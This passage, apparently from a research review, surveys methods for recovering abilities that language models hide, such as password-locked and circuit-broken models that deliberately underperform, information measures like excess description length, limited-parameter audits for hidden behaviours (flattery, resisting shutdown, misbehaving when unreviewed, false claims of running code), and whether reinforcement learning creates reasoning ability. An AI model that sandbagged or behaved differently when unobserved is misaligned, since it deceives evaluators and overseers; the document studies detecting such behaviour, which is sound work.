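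On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting at five layers recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Values above 100% mean that a model did slightly better than it had with the password, on a test of 100 questions. Le and colleagues also tried grafting on password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. It recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two versions of Mistral-7B, but 44% on Gemma-2-9B.

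These figures support the claim that steering can work, but they don't show that grafting can replace fine-tuning in a real test. Le and colleagues used the password to obtain the unlocked state, and a tester who has the password can type it in instead of grafting. They acknowledge that finding a trustworthy honest state is the hard part. When they estimated the direction without the password or any correct answers, recovery fell to about 28%.

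The honest state can come from a harmless task. A direction and value taken from a few school science questions recovered about 90% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge. But the state must come from models with the same kind of lock. A direction taken from models prompted to answer badly recovered almost nothing on password-locked models.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *Activation Flow*, use a short answer key instead of the password. For each question on the key, they take the locked model's scores for the four answer letters and set target scores in which the correct letter is clearly highest. They then look for a single vector that, when added at one layer, moves the scores towards the targets on all the questions. To find it, they repeatedly calculate how the scores respond to small changes in the vector and adjust it accordingly. Meeting every target exactly gave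 worse results on new questions than following only the five directions to which the scores responded most strongly. Tan and colleagues suspect that the weaker directions reflect peculiarities of the questions on the key.

With 40 answers, this method raised average accuracy on new questions from 5% to 85% across six locked models. Fine-tuning reached 88%, and the models scored 92% when the ability was not hidden. Forty answers to four-option questions contain at most 80 bits of information, far too little to teach school science, so the models must have had the knowledge already.

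The starting accuracy of 5% distinguishes these locks from the ones that Greenblatt and colleagues built. Guessing would score about 25%, so a model can score 5% reliably only if it recognises the right answer and avoids it. The models that Le and colleagues locked on multiple-choice questions behaved the same way. The largest had a gap of 98 percentage points, so its locked accuracy was at most 2%. A tester could tell from such a score that something was wrong. The edit may only have to stop the model from avoiding an answer it has already found, whereas undoing a convincing imitation of a weaker model could be harder.

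Le and colleagues ran one such test on models that write programs and imitate a weaker model when the password is missing. Grafting recovered between 92% and 105% of the gap on three models specialised in programming. On Qwen3-4B, a general model, it recovered 39% and lowered the score with the password by 22 percentage points.

Niyigaba and colleagues edit a different part of the network, the attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They record every head's output on 400 questions, once with a prompt that asks for correct answers and once with one that gives the model a reason to fail. They group heads whose outputs vary together. When the model is underperforming, some heads' outputs no longer vary with those of many others in their group. Switching those heads off at the last token of the prompt raised Mistral-24B's MMLU accuracy from 24% to 53%. Accuracy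 was 22% when the same number of randomly chosen heads were switched off.

Their strongest method then trains a few parameters for each selected head on four correct demonstrations. It reached 71%, against 68% for fine-tuning the whole model on the same four. Since this method also trains on demonstrations, it is better described as fine-tuning a few parameters than as an alternative to fine-tuning. Four demonstrations is also very few for multiple-choice questions, given that Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds. With sixteen demonstrations, ordinary fine-tuning overtook it on MMLU for Qwen3-32B, by 74% to 71%.

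Niyigaba and colleagues then tested their method on two password-locked models built by Hofstätter and colleagues, where its advantage over fine-tuning was larger. It reached about 52% on both, while fine-tuning the whole model reached 28% and 18%. But putting five solved examples in the prompt, with no training, reached 58% and 51%. The method didn't need the password, because they started the model's reply themselves and used its behaviour from there as a stand-in for the honest state. That works only if a prompt can already partly unlock the model.

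Circuit-broken models remain the hardest case. When Le and colleagues built one, grafting lowered its accuracy slightly, and no other method they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the gap. The model still had the ability. It did almost as well as the original with the password, and removing the parameters added by the second round of training restored the ordinary lock. A tester could have fine-tuned this model, seen little improvement and wrongly concluded that it lacked the ability. Hofstätter and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning, perhaps because of differences in the models or in how hard each team trained them.

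The choice of scoring can also make a method look better than it is. Le and colleagues tested grafting on a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues. Grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model ranked highest. When they had the model write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35% once they counted only coherent answers.

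### Are planted locks too easy to undo?

In all of these experiments, researchers hid the abilities with a short course of training. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning tends to make shallow changes, which further fine-tuning easily reverses. If a password lock is also a shallow change, that may be why one demonstration is enough to remove it, and the result would be weak evidence about abilities that ordinary training leaves hidden.

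Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why hidden abilities may be easier to recover from password-locked models than from models that underperform by accident. A password-locked model can follow a simple rule (if there is no password, answer badly), while a natural failure may depend on the context in complicated ways. The locked model has also been trained to give excellent answers to the same kind of problem, so good performance is easy to bring out, which may not be true of a neglected ability. Reinforcement learning had a further advantage because the weak policy imitated the strong one and sometimes answered correctly. The researchers conclude that their results are better evidence about deliberate underperformance than about accidental failures of elicitation.

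Training a locked model on a few of the weak policy's answers also raised its score slightly on two of the four tasks. This was unexpected, since the model already gave answers of that kind. The rise was far too small to explain the main results, but it fits the objection because it suggests that almost any further training can disturb such a lock.

Their most direct reply was to train models that were locked from the start. This was too expensive for full-sized language models, so they used small ones with 18 million parameters and an artificial task. Each problem gave four digits and a sequence of simple functions, drawn from a set of 32, for the model to apply in order. Without the password, half of the functions did nothing. One group of models learned the full task first and was locked afterwards through fine-tuning. A second group trained on locked data from the beginning. Unlocking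 the second group took two to four times as much data, but the number of demonstrations was still small.

A different experiment addresses the worry that locked models have practised the right answers. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to do mathematics well when the problem was in English and badly when it was in Spanish with a different notation for formulas. This training included no good solutions in the Spanish format, but a few demonstrations were then enough for the model to solve problems in it. The good behaviour could therefore carry over from English to a format in which the model had not practised it.

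Abilities that were hidden unintentionally might even be easier to recover than ones hidden on purpose. Nobody trained GPT-4o to hide its chess ability, and a better prompt brought out much of it. But we only know about the unintentional cases that someone managed to uncover, so there could be harder ones that nobody has found.

In a post about the experiments, Roger and Greenblatt treat the results as evidence that elicitation is fairly easy when a model can readily produce the good answer. They are more cautious about models that underperform strategically, because such models might influence how they generalise from the tester's training data. They also say the study has little bearing on a company that wants to deceive an auditor, because such a company could probably make the model resist fine-tuning too. The experiments have therefore served the first purpose in *Password-locked models*,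 testing evaluations, much more than the second.

The models locked from the start answer only part of the objection, because they too were trained throughout on correct answers to prompts containing the password. If a model had picked up an ability from scattered text and never practised it on problems like the tester's, fine-tuning might need far more than four times the usual number of demonstrations to bring it out. With that much training, it would no longer be obvious that the demonstrations had only revealed the ability and not helped to teach it.

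## How can revealing an ability be told apart from teaching it?

One way to tell them apart is to measure how much information further training adds to the model. Suppose a model fails to translate French, and 20 bits of added information are enough to make it translate well. Twenty bits hold less than three letters of plain text, so the model must have already contained the French vocabulary. If it needs several million bits, the vocabulary may have come from the training, because that is enough to hold a small dictionary. The less information the model needs to perform well, the more of the ability it already had. Researchers therefore need a way to measure the information that training adds.

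### Training a hundred parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, limits how much information training can add to a model by limiting how many parameters can be trained. The researchers trained a few randomly chosen parameters, left the rest unchanged, and measured how much of the gain from full fine-tuning this recovered. If a model scores 20% before training and 80% after full fine-tuning, a restricted run that reaches 50% has recovered half of that gain.

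Training only 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A parameter usually takes up at most 32 bits, or 4 bytes, so 100 of them hold at most 400 bytes. That is a short paragraph of plain text, which could describe a task but hardly teach one. The second result is weaker evidence that training revealed the ability rather than taught it, because 10,000 parameters could hold 40 kilobytes, as much plain text as a long book chapter.

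These figures are upper limits, and trained parameters probably hold much less. In *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much information is stored in LoRA adapters, the small sets of added parameters that are trained in a common form of fine-tuning while the original model stays frozen. They found that adapters stored a couple of bits per trained parameter, but that the number of parameters was a poor guide to the total they stored.

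The random choice of parameters also matters, because if only a few specific ones had worked, the experiment might merely have found those that switch the ability on. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* also reports that training randomly chosen parameters works about as well as LoRA when the number of trained parameters is similar. Many different small sets of parameters seem able to hold the information that training supplies.

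*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* fits a logistic curve, which is a smooth S shape, to the share of the gap recovered as the number of trained parameters grows. The fit held across model families, sizes and task types. Because the curve is smooth, it has no step that would mark where revealing stops and teaching begins.

### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues measure the information in bits, with a quantity they call excess description length (EDL). They explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

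For the first answer, she uses a code built from the model's own probabilities, so the length of the code is the model's loss on that answer. Bob decodes it with his copy. Both then train their copies on that answer in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical. Alice sends the second answer with a code built from the updated model, and they continue like this to the end of the list. If ℓᵢ is the model's loss on answer i just before it trains on that answer, the whole message takes

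MDL = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ bits.

MDL stands for minimum description length. Bob can now train on the same answers as many times as Alice did without adding to the description length, and he ends up with her finished model.

Some of the message tells Bob nothing about future questions. Even the finished model cannot predict every answer perfectly, because the wording may vary or the task may involve chance. Let L be its average loss on new questions of the same kind. If Alice and Bob had both started with the finished model, n new answers would have cost about nL bits. Subtracting this leaves the part of the message that the model absorbed and can use again:

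EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL.

In an invented example, one model needs only to see what the tester wants. Its losses on four examples are 3.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 bits, so the message takes 5.0 bits. Its final loss on new questions is 0.3 bits, so the finished model would still need 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 bits. The EDL is the difference, 3.8 bits. A second model has to learn the task. It trains on 1,000 examples, with an average first-pass loss of 2.0 bits and a final loss of 0.5 bits. Its EDL is 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 bits, nearly 400 times as much.

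An EDL can be small simply because the model learned almost nothing. If the four losses had been 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 and 2.7, with a final loss of 2.6, the EDL would be 11.4 − 10.4 = 1.0 bit, which is less than 3.8. Donoway and colleagues therefore treat an EDL that is small relative to the improvement in performance as the sign of a latent capability.

They also prove that EDL is never negative on average if no training step is expected to make the model worse on new questions. Then the early losses are, on average, at least as high as the final one. Training for too long can break this condition, because a model that memorises its examples may do worse on new ones.

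### What EDL counts and what it misses

Donoway and colleagues work through several artificial cases, the first of which uses random labels. If each question has four options, every new letter takes two bits to encode, however many the model has already seen. After 1,000 examples the message takes 2,000 bits, the final loss on new questions is still two bits each, and the EDL is 2,000 − (1,000 × 2) = 0. The model may have memorised all 1,000 letters, but none of them helps with a new question. EDL leaves out memorised material, and researchers can shuffle the labels to check that their measurement works.

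EDL can also miss a new ability that applies only to rare inputs. If a rule saves Δ bits per question on a fraction π of the questions, learning it lowers the average loss by πΔ. Suppose one question in 1,000 is about a dangerous procedure and training saves five bits on each of those. The average saving is 0.005 bits per question, so the model could learn a new ability while barely changing the EDL. A tester who cares about a rare subject has to measure EDL on that subject alone.

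Answer format can distort the measure in the other direction. "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both correct replies to "What is 2 + 2?", and a few examples show a model which kind the tester wants. Loss then drops quickly, and EDL includes that drop even if the model can't do arithmetic. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. A tester can also teach the format beforehand, for instance by putting examples in the prompt.

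The same question shows why one example can sometimes reveal so much ability. If a model is undecided between eight ways of responding, an example that singles out one of them removes three bits of uncertainty, and the model can then apply everything it knows. Donoway and colleagues mistakenly claim that a yes-or-no label can have more than one bit of mutual information with the correct rule. On average, a label cannot provide more information than the learner's uncertainty about it, which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no label. A single surprising label can supply more than one bit, but EDL includes those extra bits too. If the learner gave the label a probability of 1/8, sending it takes three bits.

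Teaching should look different when a task has many separate parts. Suppose it involves K facts, each example contains one of them at random, and knowing a fact saves one bit on every later question about it. For large K, Donoway and colleagues derive the approximate EDL per example after n examples:

EDL/n = (K/n) · [1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)].

With 100 facts, the EDL per example is about 0.05 bits after 10 examples, 0.30 after 179 and 0.10 after 1,000. It rises at first because a model that knows only a few facts still does badly on new questions, so its final loss is hardly lower than its early losses. As the model learns more facts, its final loss drops and the gap widens. Once it has seen nearly all of them, further examples add little, so the EDL per example falls. If only one fact is missing, the first example supplies it, and the EDL per example is 1 bit after one example, 1/2 after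 two and 1/3 after three. Donoway and colleagues therefore expect the EDL per example to fall from the start when training reveals an ability, and to rise first when it teaches one.

### Experiments on real models

*Bits That Count*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports that revealing an ability in a language model took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out a large share of a model's best performance. These patterns appeared on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

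Such results could be circular if the researchers decided which abilities were latent by looking at how quickly the models learned. Donoway and colleagues describe a control experiment that avoids this problem. The experimenters first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, so they knew the model had it. They then measured how much information the model needed to learn a related task. The earlier training cut that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the EDL per example fell from the start instead of rising first. Researchers can be similarly sure that password-locked models have the hidden ability, and Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that a single demonstration often unlocked theirs fits the same pattern.

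Donoway and colleagues also report that the trained parameters can hold less when fine-tuning reveals an ability than when it teaches one. Fine-tuning a small set of parameters starts to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in the first case, but only above about one bit per parameter in the second. They have no theoretical explanation for these thresholds, which makes them a less secure test than the control experiment.

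Another approach is to train models of different sizes on the same small set of examples. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 29 worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. This suggests that only the largest model already had the ability, though the comparison can't rule out that larger models learn more from each example.

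The smaller models' loss on held-out solutions improved even though their reasoning did not, presumably because they had learned what such solutions look like. EDL is a sum of losses, so it would count this as information absorbed. A tester who relied on the loss alone could mistake learning the style of the solutions for learning to reason.

A tester can also withhold the correct answers. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* describes prompting a base model with its own earlier predictions as examples, while requiring its answers to be logically consistent. Repeated fine-tuning on answers obtained this way recovered 91% to 99% of what fine-tuning on correct answers achieved. Because the answers came from the model itself, the training is very unlikely to have taught it the subject.

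That result held for training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct answers did better than self-training, and the post suggests that the larger runs were teaching the model something new. If so, the performance gap between the two methods gives a rough estimate of how much was teaching. But this estimate depends on favourable conditions. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* notes that its datasets were roughly balanced, had objective answers, and had no feature more conspicuous than the truth. Its methods did significantly worse in more realistic settings, where a gap could mean that self-training had failed to bring out an ability the model already had.

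### Finding hidden behaviours by limiting parameters

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to audit models. An auditor may suspect that a model flatters users or ignores dangers in some situation, without knowing which. The auditor fine-tunes the model on plain examples of the bad behaviour and observes how readily the model learns the behaviour, instead of searching for the prompt that triggers it.

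The method updates a random fraction p of the trainable parameters, usually for 100 steps. Every few steps, another language model scores how strongly the answers to new prompts show the behaviour. Kane and colleagues divide this score by the score from updating all the trainable parameters. A ratio of 0.9, for example, means that the restricted training produced nearly as much of the behaviour as unrestricted training. The researchers expect a higher ratio if the model already had the behaviour.

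The ratio is hard to interpret by itself, so it is compared with two kinds of control. One is a similar model believed to lack the behaviour, and the other is a different behaviour that the same model is not believed to have.

The experiment used five versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained to misbehave in one particular way when its instructions implied that nobody would review its replies. Five control versions always behaved well. Ten standard attacks, such as writing the start of the model's reply for it, drew out the bad behaviour at about the same rate from both groups. Fine-tuning a limited set of parameters on 450 examples distinguished each misbehaving version from its control, although the examples never mentioned the lack of review.

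| Model | Hidden behaviour | Control | Parameters trained where the difference was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five versions of Qwen3-8B | Flattery, ignoring risks, laziness, resisting shutdown, impulsive advice | Versions that always behave well | Mostly 3–10%; 10–50% for laziness |
| Seven models from AuditBench, a collection built to test auditing methods | Various, such as inventing citations | Qwen3-14B | 10–20% |
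| Gemma3-27b-it | Apparent distress in long conversations | Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B | 15–25% |
| Gemma3-27b-it | Apparent distress in long conversations | Answering in Greek; constant references to birds | 5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Claiming to have run code | Lashing out in anger; recommending hard drugs | 5–10% |

The last three rows are the most persuasive because Kane and colleagues had not planted those behaviours. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, training 5% of the parameters gave a ratio of 0.64 for the false claims about running code and 0.00 for both control behaviours. An earlier search through a very large number of prompts had found the false claims but neither control behaviour.

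The control behaviours may have been harder to learn for unrelated reasons. Safety training probably pushes a model away from recommending drugs, and answering an English question in Greek is a larger change than complaining about a puzzle. Comparing models avoids this problem because every model trains on the same examples. In a test of all five behaviours on all five altered versions of Qwen3-8B, four models learned their own hidden behaviour most readily, but none of the five learned laziness readily, including the one that already had it.

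The fraction of parameters is also critical. If it is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, all of them learn the behaviour. The auditor therefore has to try several fractions and must already have examples of the behaviour. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. They also chose the seven AuditBench models partly because they displayed their hidden behaviours clearly, so the method might do worse on harder cases.

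Limited-parameter fine-tuning detects a model's behavioural tendencies rather than its abilities. Any of these models could write a flattering or distressed reply, and the method estimates how close each is to doing so by default. For a dangerous ability such as designing a weapon, a tester would need to know whether the model could do it at all, which Kane and colleagues did not test.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

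The view that fine-tuning mostly reveals abilities is older than these measurements. In 2023, "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reported that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples was enough to make a base model follow instructions well. The paper proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people.

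*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* recounts two objections to the hypothesis. The first is that performance on many tasks keeps improving long after the first few examples, which would be surprising if the model already had the capability. The second is that training only a model's output layer is not enough for mathematical reasoning, so more than the output layer must change. Both objections depend on what "knowledge" and "capabilities" mean, which the original hypothesis did not define.

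The 2026 restatement replaces them with a length. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, the *task complexity* is

C(T_δ | θ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use the model.

The hypothesis then holds that many tasks need a very long program without the model but only a short one with it. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of parameter changes, so evidence from all three can be compared by program length. When it contains training examples, the model compresses them, much as Alice compresses her answers.

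The researchers tested base versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems on which Kojima and colleagues had tried step-by-step prompting. The models initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer ones did little better. Some of the first jump was probably due to format, but 545 bytes is too little information to teach a model arithmetic and English comprehension.

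This framework answers the first objection by making the target score part of the question. A model may need 545 bytes to reach 72% and far more to reach 90%, so the ability can be latent up to one score and absent above it. The researchers found that training only the output layer gave programs that were neither short nor effective, and they see no reason to count only the knowledge that this method can reach.

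Some base models needed very long programs to get their best results. The 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 reached its highest GSM8K score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. After the developers' own post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits added little for the models tested. The researchers take this to mean that post-training made existing abilities easier to reach. But the post-training data included the training sets of both benchmarks used in this comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from teaching. The researchers also have no good way to estimate how long the programs would be without a model, so half of the restated hypothesis remains unmeasured.

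Abilities can also become latent during the original training. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) followed image generators as they learned concepts such as colour and size from simple artificial data. At some points in training, intervening on a model's internal representations produced the right image, but ordinary prompts worked only after more training. Part of the later training must therefore have improved the connection between the prompt's words and an ability the model already had. Results from small models and artificial images are weak evidence about large language models, but they show that when an ability appears can depend on the test used.

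### A line or a scale?

None of these measures supplies a natural boundary between revealing an ability and teaching it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* finds no principled way to choose the program length and score at which adaptation counts as superficial. The rise and fall in EDL per example also changes by degrees. For the separate facts, the peak comes after about 1.79K examples when K, the number of missing facts, is large, so it moves steadily later as K grows. A model that lacks three facts out of 100 falls between one that only needs its ability revealed and one that needs extensive teaching.

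The hard case from the first section, in which 500 worked solutions raise a model's score from 10% to 60%, can therefore be measured in bits. An EDL of 40 bits would mean that most of the ability was already there, while 4,000 bits would mean that the solutions supplied a good deal of it. If the EDL were 400 bits, it would be most informative to report that number along with the improved score.

The EDL also depends on how the tester trains the model. The invented model above absorbed 3.8 bits from four examples. With a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, its first-pass losses might instead be 3.0, 2.6, 2.2 and 1.8. If further passes over the same examples still bring the final loss down to 0.3, the EDL is 9.6 − 1.2 = 8.4 bits, more than double the earlier figure, even though the model, the examples and the final performance are the same. Donoway and colleagues regard this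 as a feature, because some training methods are more efficient than others, and they advise testers to keep the method fixed when comparing models. So far their framework covers only training on example answers, and they say that training by reward needs further work.

Keeping the method fixed makes comparisons fair, but whether a model had an ability before training shouldn't depend on a learning rate that someone chose afterwards. One remedy is to measure the least information that any method would need, as task complexity does. No procedure can compute that minimum in general. Any program that researchers find gives only an upper bound, because a shorter one may exist.

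If a short message produces a large improvement on new questions, the ability was mostly there, but if only a long message works, the ability may have been missing or the training may have been inefficient. For example, fine-tuning failed to recover most of the ability in Le and colleagues' circuit-broken model, even though it was there all along. A high EDL for a dangerous task should therefore not reassure a developer much unless several good training methods all give one.

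Even a short message can supply something essential. A four-digit safe code contains about 13 bits, but someone who doesn't know it can't open the safe. Similarly, a model might understand every step of a procedure except for one secret setting, which a single sentence could supply. Measured by information, nearly all of the ability was already latent, but a user who doesn't know the setting can't write that sentence. The length of a message is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. Task complexity has the same limitation, because it measures the length of the finished program and not the work of finding it.

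A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much information is missing and who could supply it. Donoway and colleagues argue that people with few resources could bring out a latent capability. Their argument is strongest when the missing information is widely available, such as a few correct answers or the format of a reply, and much weaker when it is secret.

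## Does reinforcement learning create abilities or bring out existing ones?

The measures in the previous section apply to training on example answers. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's own answers and rewards correct ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of training the main driver behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The model sees only its own worked solutions, so it may have been able to produce all of them before this training, but researchers disagree about whether it could.

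### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples several answers to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A standard algorithm called GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. GRPO rescales these values, then makes answers with positive values more probable and those with negative values less probable. If all eight answers are wrong, every value is zero and the problem has no effect on the model.

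Greenblatt and colleagues had the same problem with their locked mathematics models, which rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof by Davis and Recht that no algorithm of this family can make progress if the base model never answers correctly.

The reward also carries little information. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, point out that a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit per answer. It reaches that maximum when the model succeeds half the time, but supplies only about 0.08 bits when the model succeeds 1% of the time. Still, eight answers to each of 10,000 problems could supply up to 80,000 bits, which is enough for the model to learn something.

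The need for a correct sample doesn't settle the dispute, because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Reinforcing a correct answer to one problem may therefore raise the chance of solving another that the model has never solved. The two sides disagree about how often this happens.

### When the base model overtakes the trained one

Yue and colleagues tested whether trained models could solve problems that their base models couldn't. They gave both models many tries at each problem and compared pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k tries. The result can depend on k. Suppose a trained model has a 90% chance per try of solving each of 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, while its base model has a 5% chance per try on every problem. With one try per problem, the trained model would be expected to solve 54% of the problems and the base model 5%, but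 with 100 tries, the trained model would solve about 60% and the base model about 99%.

| Tries per problem (k) | Trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 5% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 60% | 99% |

On 60% of the problems, training made the model 18 times as likely to succeed, but it left the model unable to solve the rest. The trained model is the better choice for a user who wants one answer, though the base model can solve a wider range of problems.

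Yue and colleagues found curves that crossed in this way when they compared base models with versions that other researchers had trained by GRPO on school and competition mathematics. The base models were Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. On all six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models did better with one try, but the base models did better with many. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. When Yue and colleagues trained a model themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

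Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, the school mathematics set, and for five of the six they could judge on AIME 2024. The trained model's figures were 23 of 25 and four of six. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the base model's lead, though the AIME sample is tiny. The curves also crossed on programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

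Yue and colleagues also compared a base model with a version trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. That version scored well above the base model throughout the pass@k curve. The test can therefore detect when training widens a model's range of abilities, and it detected no widening after reinforcement learning.

Yue and colleagues go further and claim that the trained models' reasoning already exists among the answers the base model would produce. Their direct evidence is thin, since it comes from two AIME problems on which the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. The review recounts a more general argument, that reinforcement learning can't widen a model's range because it never introduces a token outside the base model's distribution. This argument is too broad, because a language model gives some probability to every token, so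 its distribution includes every possible text, even proofs that nobody has found. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, and they base their case on the base model finding one within 128 or 1,024 tries.

### Similar gains with little or no training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's likely answers even likelier, sampling from the base model in a way that favors likely answers should have a similar effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling whole answers in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the base model's probability of giving answer x and α = 4. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

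The usual way to favour likely text is to lower the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. This can give different results from sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. The first beginning leads to a single answer with probability 0.40, and the second leads to two answers with probability 0.30 each. If sharpening raises probabilities to the fourth power, applying it to the first choice alone gives 0.40⁴ against 0.60⁴, so the model picks the second beginning 84% of the time. Applying it to whole answers gives 0.40⁴ against 0.30⁴ + 0.30⁴, so the model picks the first beginning 61% of the time. Sharpening whole answers makes the model less likely to choose an opening that is probable only because it leads to many individually less probable answers.

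Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du use an approximation. Their program picks a random point in the answer, rewrites everything after it, and usually keeps the new version if the model assigns it a higher probability. It repeats this many times, without training the model or using known correct answers.

| Model | Benchmark | Base model | Low temperature | Whole-answer sampling | Trained by GRPO |
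|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, whole-answer sampling came within four points of GRPO for both Qwen models. It beat GRPO on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, but GRPO had trained only on mathematics. The Phi results do little to settle the dispute, because GRPO hardly improved that model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, lowering the temperature, which requires no extra computation, provided about two-thirds of GRPO's gain on MATH-500. Whole-answer sampling uses nearly nine times as many tokens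 as ordinary sampling. With many tries on MATH-500, whole-answer sampling also kept up with the base model's score, while the GRPO model's score levelled off.

Morris and colleagues trained only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total, which control fixed adjustments to the network. Training them with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same numbers reached only 83%. They suggest that supervised training has to fit both the useful structure and the incidental wording of a worked solution, whereas a reward singles out what leads to a right answer.

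An update of 26 bytes is too small to have taught the model arithmetic, but the size of the gain is uncertain because Morris and colleagues also cite a score of 88.2% for the model before this training, from earlier work with a different setup. The effect is clearer on harder benchmarks. Training 13 parameters raised the average score across six benchmarks, including GSM8K, from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%. The researchers tested only mathematics and started from a model that had already had instruction training. They also found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance.

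*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports a compatible result. Training changed which outputs the model produced but did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct rewards with worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

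| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they can't have taught the model any. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% or 35% of answers without code (the paper gives both figures). After training with random rewards, it used code more than 90% of the time.

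A prompt had a similar effect. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell by more than 20. Their *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes a prompt of meaningless filler that raised the Qwen model's score by 19.4 points over its default prompt. The untrained score of about 50% was therefore far below what the model could do. Karan and Du report almost the same baseline for this model, so part of their gain may also come from correcting a poor starting point.

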